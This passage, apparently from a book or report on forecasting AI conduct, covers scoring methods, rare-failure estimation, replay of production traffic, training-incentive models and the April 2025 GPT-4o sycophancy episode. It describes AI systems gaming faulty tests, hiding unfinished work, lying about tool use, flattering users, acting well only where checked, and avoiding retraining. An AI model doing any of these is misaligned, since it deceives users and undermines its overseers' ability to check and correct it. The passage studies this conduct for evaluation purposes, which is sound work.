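The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For each case, take the gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the gaps and average them over the N cases:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

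A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *CUAAudit* (2026), which uses the score to grade models that judge whether other agents have finished their tasks, describes it as strictly proper. Under a strictly proper score, forecasters get their best expected result only by stating the probability they believe. An evaluator who thinks a breach has a 26% chance can expect a score of about 0.19 by saying 26%, and 0.26 by saying 0%.

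Suppose the company has logs of 200 tasks, and the agent broke the rule in 16 of them. It broke the rule in 3 of the 150 tasks with little pressure to finish and in 13 of the 50 with a lot. The next 100 tasks include 50 of each kind, and the agent breaks the rule in 1 low-pressure task and 13 high-pressure tasks. Three forecasters would have done as follows.

| Forecast | Low pressure | High pressure | Brier score |
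|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the published rule | 0% | 0% | 0.140 |
| Pool the whole record | 8% | 8% | 0.124 |
| Split the record by pressure | 2% | 26% | 0.106 |

A forecaster who trusts the rule loses no points in the 86 cases without a breach and 1 point in each of the 14 with one, for a total of 14 points over the 100 cases. With the pooled forecast of 8%, the penalty is 0.92², or about 0.85, for each breach and 0.08², or 0.0064, for each of the other cases, for a total of 12.4 points. The forecaster who splits the record loses 0.98 points on the 50 low-pressure cases and 9.62 on the high-pressure ones, for a total of 10.6.

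The pooled forecast is also badly calibrated. It gave every case an 8% chance of a breach, but 14% of them were breaches, because only a quarter of the logged tasks were high-pressure, compared with half of the new ones. A forecaster who allowed for the new mix but couldn't tell the tasks apart would give every case a 14% chance. That forecast would be perfectly calibrated overall and would score 0.120, so most of the improvement from 0.124 to 0.106 comes from knowing which tasks were risky.

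Brier scores are hard to read on their own because they depend on how common the event is. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly, also uses a rescaled version in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. On a simple scale of this kind, the split forecast gets only 0.12, because its Brier score of 0.106 is 12% lower than the 0.120 from predicting the average. Even a forecaster who knew for certain that the risks were 2% and 26% could expect to do no better without learning more about the individual tasks.

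The example favors the split record because the new cases repeat the old rates exactly. With only 50 high-pressure tasks in the record, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 40%. If 8 of the new high-pressure tasks had ended in a breach instead of 13, the split and pooled forecasts would both have scored 0.082.

Evaluators have reason to consider pressure before they see any results. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and conversations that escalate over several turns, and found tendencies that single-turn tests miss. Models that did well in one category, such as honesty, also tended to do well in others, so a forecaster with few cases of one kind of conduct can rely a little on the record of another. Splitting the record further, by type of task or by client, soon leaves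 only two or three cases in each group.

### Where the record comes from

The 200 tasks in the example came from the company's own use of the agent. Most evaluators have to work with less suitable records, and they need to know who chose the cases and how closely those cases match the use they are forecasting.

| Source | Who chose the cases | Match with ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | The developer, often because the cases are hard | Poor for rates, better for comparing models |
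| Outside audits | The auditor, often in search of particular failures | Usually poor, as auditors rarely see real conversations |
| Real user traffic | Users, after the developer's privacy filters | Close, but it exists only after release |
| Replayed user traffic | Users of an earlier model | Fairly close for chat, harder to achieve for agents with tools |
| Incident reports | Whoever noticed a problem and reported it | Unknown, because nobody counts the uses that went well |

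How test prompts are selected can greatly change the failure rate. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests consist of real prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 failed the test on sexual content 6.7% of the time but produced disallowed sexual content in only 0.11% of its replies to ChatGPT users. As a forecast for ordinary use, the test result would have been too high by a factor of about 60. The tests are still worth running because they find failures that ordinary conversations would take a long time to reveal.

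Audits can also rank models well even when the misconduct rates they measure say little about rates outside the audit. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared 11 models' behavior in ordinary chats with their results on Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misconduct such as deception. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Behavior in ordinary chats may help predict serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up.

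Incident reports, like the lawsuits that reach the Supreme Court, are an unrepresentative sample of a much larger number of events. Twenty reports could come from a thousand uses or a billion. They do show that a behaviour is possible, and they often describe the conditions in which it happened, which the evaluator can then recreate in tests.

Companies often collect data on real traffic for another purpose, so it can miss the behaviour in question, even though it seems the obvious best source. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and task completion measure whether a product meets the goals of the company deploying it, not whether users can check its answers. In the office example, a log that counted tasks the agent had marked as complete would record every breach as a success. Someone still has to read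 the cases and look for breaches.

### What a clean record proves

If the evaluator runs 300 independent trials and finds no breach, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. When there are no breaches, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound.

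A 1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Larger samples help detect rarer failures, but only in proportion to their size. Sheahan and Carroll note that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 30 examples.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. If the evaluator ran a single prompt 300 times, the bound covers only that prompt. If all the trials were low-pressure, it doesn't cover high-pressure work. If the grader notices only half of all breaches, the true upper bound is about 2%. Short tests are easy to pass, since the office agent, with its 2% breach rate under low pressure, would get through 50 low-pressure trials without a breach more than a third of the time.

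Testing each prompt only once hides a lot of this risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always picked its most probable next word. But when the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

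### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

Measuring a rare behaviour directly takes a huge number of trials. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n the number of trials. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million trials.

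An evaluator can use fewer test tasks if she deliberately oversamples the risky cases and then corrects for it, a method called importance sampling. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve a damaged file, and the agent fails on 1 in 100 of those and never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so she will probably see no failures in 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. If half of the 1,000 tasks involve damaged files instead, she can expect about 5 failures. Damaged files are 50 times as common in this sample as in real use, so she counts each failure as one fiftieth. Five failures then count as 0.1, which gives the correct rate of 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

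This works well when failures cluster, as they did when Kim and colleagues tested models on school-level maths problems. They varied the names and numbers in each problem and found that a single value often accounted for most of the errors. For example, about 82% of the small model gpt-oss-20b's failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. Their program learns which values cause failures, tests those more often and corrects the result for the extra testing. At best, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. They also found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy could differ in failure rate by a factor of 2.4.

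Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from this altered version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually don't have. They tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before they answer.

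Their estimates show how much the wording of a request can matter. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. An evaluator who tests one wording learns very little about the others.

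Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small test, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, and the worst of 90,000 queries will generally be riskier than the worst of 900. To estimate how much riskier, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries, extend it until the share is 1 in 90,000, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

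When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all misuse tests of this kind, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety forecast. However, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and a model can give the same information in other words. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, which fails if attackers change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

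Evaluators without access to a model's weights can search for rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, tries variations on them, and repeats. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and a tenth of those pass the third, about 1 in 1,000 pass all three. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the researchers used it to measure excessive length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as in open models. But the prompts are random strings of word pieces that no user would type. The researchers can compare models under the same conditions, but they describe their figures as reference measures, not estimates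 of how often the behaviour will happen in use.

An evaluator may also want examples of a rare failure, to see what it looks like. Progress on this seems slower. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen rare behaviour. No earlier training method did better than the simple baseline of sampling until some real examples turn up and then training a copy of the model on them.

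### Tests built from production traffic

OpenAI has done something close to the full forecasting procedure on its own models. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model graded the new replies for misbehaviour, and the rate it found was the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made those for earlier models retrospectively.

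The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. One used the Challenging Prompts tests, and the other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The replayed conversations were much better than the Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among the 13 disallowed-content categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replayed conversations had the right direction in 12, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts.

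Predicting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
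| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast was closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not more accurate overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. However, an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. A client who wanted to know how often GPT-5.4 would misrepresent unfinished work would have got a slightly more accurate estimate from the previous model's rate than from the forecast.

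The worst miss was the calculator behaviour, which was 21 times as common as forecast. This mistake would barely change the Brier score, because the forecast was off by about 34 incidents per 100,000 replies, and squaring that proportion gives about one ten-millionth. For rare events, Williams and colleagues therefore compared the methods with a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecaster who gives a very low probability to something that then happens repeatedly. They also reported errors as multiples.

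Differences between the replay and the live product caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less. OpenAI can work on reducing the differences between the replay and the product. Replaying also helps because models are much less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests.

The study also shows why evaluators should register their forecasts. The researchers filed a first set before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, improved their method, and filed a second set in April, the day before they looked at the results. They then found mistakes in both baselines, and correcting them made their method look worse. Its advantage over the Challenging Prompts weakened from p = 0.006 to a borderline p = 0.047. Because the earlier versions are on file, readers can see what changed and when.

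Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model asked to pick the real session then chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without that help, the judge chose the imitation 11.6% of the time.

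Even a perfect replay of one million sampled conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and programs that use the models directly, so its forecasts may not apply to them.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. They were far worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, including misrepresenting work as complete. A company with an office agent would therefore learn little from WildChat about the rule that matters to it.

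OpenAI reports that it has already used the replay results to decide on fixes and releases. This complicates scoring, because if a developer sees a forecast of frequent misbehaviour and fixes the model before release, the forecast will be wrong even though it was useful. Anyone scoring such forecasts needs to know what the developer changed after seeing them.

### Predicting new cases from old ones

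Replaying conversations requires running the new model. Other researchers have tried to predict a model's answers from its earlier ones, as Holmes's lawyer predicted a court's rulings from its past rulings. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and guessing the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

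They then fitted a simple behavioural model, which assumes that the AI system acts on a single degree of belief, z, about each case and that the probability of choosing an action rises with z. They estimated z from the system's answers to some of the questions and predicted its answers to the rest. For the most capable systems, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker systems were much less predictable. The predictions for capable systems stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the model in two areas and tested it in the third. However, the forecaster always had several of the system's answers about the case in question, which an evaluator trying to predict what an agent will do next month would not have.

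*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tests forecasts of whether models will succeed at tasks. A predictor based on what each task demands was almost perfectly calibrated for 15 models, and clearly better calibrated than two predictors based on the task's text. Those results are for new tasks of the same kind as the old ones, which are the easiest to forecast.

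The most discouraging results come from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), who tried in *Strangers to Themselves* to predict how behaviour would vary across new conditions. They used nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks, and twelve model entries, some of which were the same model with and without reasoning. To test flattery, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and a good forecaster would know which school subjects made this most frequent. They scored forecasts by correlation, where 1 means the forecast tracks the differences perfectly and 0 means it doesn't track them at all.

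Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, read each model's record under other conditions and predicted its behaviour under new ones. Its forecasts had an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.30 with the results, depending on the method, compared with 0.04 for the models' own predictions from a description of the situation. An evaluator would have done better still by using the average behaviour of the other models under each new condition, which had a correlation of 0.53 even though it uses no information about the model being predicted.

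Blandfort and Pawar meant that average to separate what models share from what is peculiar to each, but it is also hard to beat as a baseline. It works best where models have the same weaknesses. On the tests of cheating, its correlation was 0.89, against 0.55 for the analyst's better method. On one of the two tests of whether agents keep to a policy, where models differ much more, its correlation was −0.09, and the analyst's better method reached only 0.04. Running the model again on new scenarios similar to the original tests didn't help much either, with an average correlation of 0.14 across the evaluations. The best available evidence about an agent that has to follow a rule is probably that agent's record at the same kind of work.

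## Forecasting from incentives

A new model has no track record in ordinary use, but its developer knows what training rewarded. An evaluator can use that information to forecast the model's conduct before release. She lists everything that raised the reward, works out which behaviours would have scored well, and compares them with the published rules. Where they conflict, she predicts the behaviour that training rewarded.

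The hard part is making the list of incentives complete. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, describe engineers who were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. It improved for a while, then began turning away near the edge and flying out. Whenever the drone left the circle, the engineers had switched it off and someone had carried it back inside, so the program had correctly learned that leaving was a good way to get back to the centre. The engineers took a long time to realise this because they hadn't thought of the person carrying the drone as part of its training.

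The same method works on the office agent from the last section, whose published rules require it to admit when it has left work unfinished. Suppose that in training the agent lost 2 points whenever it admitted unfinished work, and 5 points whenever the grader caught it hiding some. Hiding unfinished work scored better on average if the grader caught fewer than 40% of attempts. The evaluator should predict breaches mainly in the kinds of work that the grader checked badly, and she can test this prediction against the company's logs.

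### Checking whether agreement pays

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how to forecast whether training will increase it. Many developers train a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. Before a model is trained on that reward, a forecaster can give it prompts that contain a false belief, collect many answers, and score them with the reward model. If the answers that agree with the user score higher on average than those that correct the user, light training on the reward will make the model agree more often.

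In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 1 point, and every correction earns half a point. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the model then agrees 40% of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 65% of the time.

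The model's initial rate of agreement matters as much as the reward. If the same model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, training with β = 2 would have raised this to just 2.7%. Training therefore adds little sycophancy to a model that is already confident of the facts.

Comparing average rewards can fail when training optimizes strongly for reward, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards may then outweigh many mediocre ones. Still, Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift. A developer could check for this gap before training. Outsiders rarely have the reward model, so they have to guess at the gap from what they know about the raters.

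### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more general account called the behavioral selection model. It treats a trained system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", or internal computations that affect what the system does. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for nearby rubbish. If training rewards picking up rubbish, that pattern gains influence over the robot's later actions. The forecaster has to work out which patterns training will strengthen.

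The forecaster draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect both, and the resulting reward determines how much influence a pattern will have after release. For each candidate pattern, the forecaster works out what it would make the agent do in training, then follows the arrows from those actions to see how much influence the pattern would gain.

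Suppose a task has ten tests and one of them is faulty. An agent that tries to write correct code passes nine. An agent that tries to pass every test adds a special case for the faulty one and passes all ten, and it can increase its reward further by writing comments that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore favours the second agent, although the developer wanted the first.

Some forecasts also depend on what the system can do. For example, a pattern might aim for a high reward figure in the log files. If the agent can edit the logs without changing the reward that training uses, editing them does not lead training to strengthen the pattern. If the agent can raise the figure only by passing the tests, training strengthens the pattern just as it would one that aims at passing tests.

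The researchers don't expect training to find the highest-scoring behaviour every time. Pretraining leaves habits that later training may barely change, and an agent that never tries a trick during training can't be rewarded for it. Developers also test their models before release and retrain those that misbehave. The graph therefore shows which direction training pushes the system, but the forecaster still has to judge how far it has moved.

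### One training record, several motives

The model's main limit is that very different motives can produce the same behaviour in training. "Motive" here means a regularity in what the system does, with no claim about what goes on inside it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses "fitness-seeking" for the pursuit of reward, or of something closely tied to it, such as being the system the developer deploys. A system could earn the same reward through a set of narrower habits, such as writing special code for known tests and flattering users. It could also behave well strategically, so that it can pursue some other goal later.

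These systems would act differently once conditions change:

| What drives the system | Coding task with a faulty test | Truthful offer of high reward for a harmful act | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of reward | Passes the faulty test | Accepts | Looks for whatever is likely to score well |
| Pursuit of deployment | Passes the faulty test | Refuses, since accepting could lead to retraining | Does whatever is likely to keep it in use |
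| Patchwork of habits | Passes the faulty test | Depends on the habits | Applies old habits, which may not fit |

Researchers call the offer in the third column an "honest test", because they tell the system the truth about its situation. It is difficult to get the system to act as though the offer is real. Redwood Research warns that developers who train a model against such tests may teach it to distrust them, or may replace a motive they can detect with one they can't.

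Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers fitness-seeking increasingly common in practice. It gives examples of current systems that write code to fit the tests, train on test data and play down problems to score well. It predicts that such systems will do good work only where someone might check it. The point system already led to this forecast for the office agent, and a patchwork of habits would lead to the same one.

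The company could learn more by announcing a new check. Redwood expects fitness-seeking systems to adapt quickly when told what will earn reward, if they have learned to rely on such descriptions. An agent acting from habit would probably change less. If breaches fell sharply only in the newly checked work, that would be some evidence of fitness-seeking, although an agent that is just good at following instructions might respond the same way.

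Critics of the behavioral selection model objected that it leaves out reflection. A capable system may reason about its own aims and change them in ways that training never rewarded. One of the model's authors later agreed that this was the most important omission and that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives. He also expects systems to pick up aims from one another during use, much as people do from their culture, but he still considers the model useful for the short to medium term. The objection seems strongest for agents that run for weeks and share a memory, because they have much more opportunity to drift from what training rewarded than a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh.

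### The machine as the bad man

Legal scholars had already made forecasts of this kind by treating the machine as Holmes's bad man. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, argues that companies will design robots to minimise legal liability, whatever moral philosophers recommend. In his main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car can either hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger.

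Suppose each injury costs $1 million in damages. Under strict liability, where the company pays for any harm its car causes, hitting the teenagers costs $5 million and swerving costs $1 million, so Casey predicts the car will swerve. Under a rule of contributory negligence, the company owes the teenagers nothing because their own carelessness helped to cause the accident. Swerving still costs $1 million, so the prediction is that the car will stay on course, even though the moral choice is the same under both rules.

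Someone could test this prediction by comparing cars sold under the two rules. But liability is only one of the costs a company faces. Lemley and Casey note that people may refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice its driver, and the lost sales could outweigh the damages. Publicity matters too. In 2016 a Mercedes executive implied that the company's future cars would protect their occupants even at the expense of pedestrians' lives. After an outcry, Mercedes said the press had misquoted him.

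Lemley and Casey also ask what a sanction could mean for a machine. A programmer can encode a law as an absolute ban or as a cost that the machine weighs against other costs. A car with an absolute ban on running red lights would stay put even if a truck were about to hit it, so Lemley and Casey expect programmers to use costs in most cases. A car programmed that way would run the light whenever the benefit exceeded the expected fine, and they conclude that Holmes's bad man "will finally be brought to corporeal form".

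Holmes's bad man fears prison and wants to keep his money, but a machine responds to penalties only if someone has built it to. For a language model, the nearest thing to a penalty is a low score in training. A court judgment against the developer does not change the model until the developer retrains it, adds a filter or alters its instructions.

The legal incentive therefore falls mostly on companies, and it can have much less effect on how the machine behaves. The designer, the supplier of the training data and the owner may each expect one of the others to pay. Engineers may know little about the company's legal costs, and its sales staff may have targets that conflict with safety. Companies may also hide harm that outsiders would struggle to detect. Before forecasting from a penalty, an evaluator needs to find out who would pay it and whether they control how the system behaves.

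Courts have some options with AI systems that they lack with people. They can order a company to change its software, and an update can reach machines that customers already own. They can also order a system shut down, which Lemley and Casey call the "robot death penalty". This stops the harm even if the threat of shutdown does not deter the system.

They expected most robots not to distinguish forbidden conduct from conduct that merely carries a penalty, but this part of their account fits language models less well. Language models learn from human writing, which often draws that distinction, and some developers also train them on written principles. An evaluator who looked only at penalties would miss whatever effect this training has.

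### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The case is unusually useful because OpenAI described both the change in rewards and its decision to release the update.

The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated two weeks before the release, includes a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It tells the assistant not to flatter users, agree with them all the time, or change its position solely to agree with them. When someone asks for criticism, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the updated model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted for it.

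OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

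OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, where a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the positive results over their impressions and released the model.

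OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the reporters' version suggests that staff had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI implies.

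OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

### Whether anyone could have forecast it

Someone who knew about the new reward signal had good reason to expect more flattery. Five months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had repeatedly trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through,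 the kind of breach the office company worries about.

The experiment also gave reason to expect the failure of OpenAI's tests, because standard evaluations often found no substantial increase in sycophancy or toxicity after the harmful training. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the others. The researchers had chosen settings where they expected trouble and used language models as the users, so the results could support a forecast of the direction of change in ChatGPT but not of its size.

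An evaluator could have made such a forecast testable by asking whether, on a fixed set of prompts, the update would endorse false beliefs and praise poor work more often than the previous version. If she had given this an 80% chance and it had happened, as OpenAI's description suggests it would have, her Brier score would have been 0.04.

One success is weak evidence of skill, though, especially for someone who predicts flattery every time. Suppose she had given the same 80% forecast for five updates and sycophancy had risen in only two. Her average score would have been 0.40, far worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% each time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it published its account, so a fair test would cover all of them, including any that made the model less flattering.

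She would also have needed inside information. OpenAI explained the new reward signal only on 2 May, after withdrawing the update. It had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes. Even OpenAI's staff would have struggled to predict the size of the effect, which depended on how several changes combined.

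The same reward could have explained the opposite result, though the incentive explanation looks obvious in hindsight. If the update had made GPT-4o blunter and more accurate, people could have pointed out that users give wrong answers a thumbs-down. OpenAI itself says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI is also cautious in its diagnosis and reports no experiment that repeated the training without the new signal.

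Some warnings did come first. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark is a recollection, so memos staff wrote at the time would be better evidence. The expert testers also gave their warning before the release, but they based it on using the model, so it supports forecasting from past conduct rather than from incentives.

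The published rule was a poor guide to how this update would behave, but it may have helped people notice the failure. OpenAI says its hands-on testers know the Model Spec thoroughly, and some of them noticed something wrong that the numerical tests did not detect.

### What the developer gains

Outsiders usually know more about a developer's business than about the reward signals it uses in training. Knowing the developer's commercial incentives helps them forecast its decisions, such as which version of a model it will release and which warnings it will ignore. Those forecasts in turn help them predict how the model will behave.

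By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in the A/B tests preferred the flattering version and were more likely to return to it daily. This pattern probably extends beyond OpenAI's users. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people who had dealt with a sycophantic AI were more likely to say they would use it again. A forecaster who knew only that OpenAI valued returning users could have guessed it would release the version users were more likely to return to.

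The same forecaster might not have predicted the withdrawal. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update, and the damage to OpenAI's reputation quickly became a stronger incentive than the test results. But the company went back only to the March version, because an older one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, so the restored version had the same fault to some degree.

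Later events were also hard to predict from usage alone. In August 2025, after months of reports about users in distress, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality. Someone who predicted more flattery with every release would have been right in April but wrong in August. A better forecast would have weighed the gain in users against the harm from lawsuits and bad publicity, and been updated as either changed.

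Advertising gives developers another reason to put their own interests ahead of the user's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding about thirty tokens to the user's prompt removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, although harmful sponsored products remained a concern. The same commercial incentive can therefore produce different conduct depending on whether the user knows what to ask, so a forecast has to specify which kind of user it covers.

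Commercial incentives are also too general to predict where a fault will appear. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and called these two subjects exceptions. Anthropic presumably wants satisfied customers whatever they ask about, so its business interests can't explain the difference. Perhaps graders find it harder to tell good advice from flattery on these subjects. A forecaster could test this by checking whether sycophancy is also more common on other subjects where graders disagree.

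## Testing what a model says about itself against what it does

An evaluator who has studied a model's track record and incentives can also ask the model about itself. Asking takes little effort, and the answers may help predict what the model will do. One statistical model predicted Supreme Court decisions better when it had transcripts of what the justices said in court. The company with the office agent could ask it three kinds of questions.

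| Kind of self-report | Question to the office agent | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General values | Is it important to admit unfinished work? | Compare the answer with the agent's choices over many tasks |
| Reason for one choice | Why did you present this report as complete? | Change the supposed reason and see whether the choice changes |
| Prediction | Would you have admitted the gap if the deadline had been next week? | Run the task with that deadline |

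Researchers have tested how well a model's conduct can be predicted from its explanations of particular choices, its stated general values, and its predictions about itself. The explanations usually give a forecaster some help with similar cases. The stated values are a less dependable guide, and models without special training are poor at predicting themselves.

### General values

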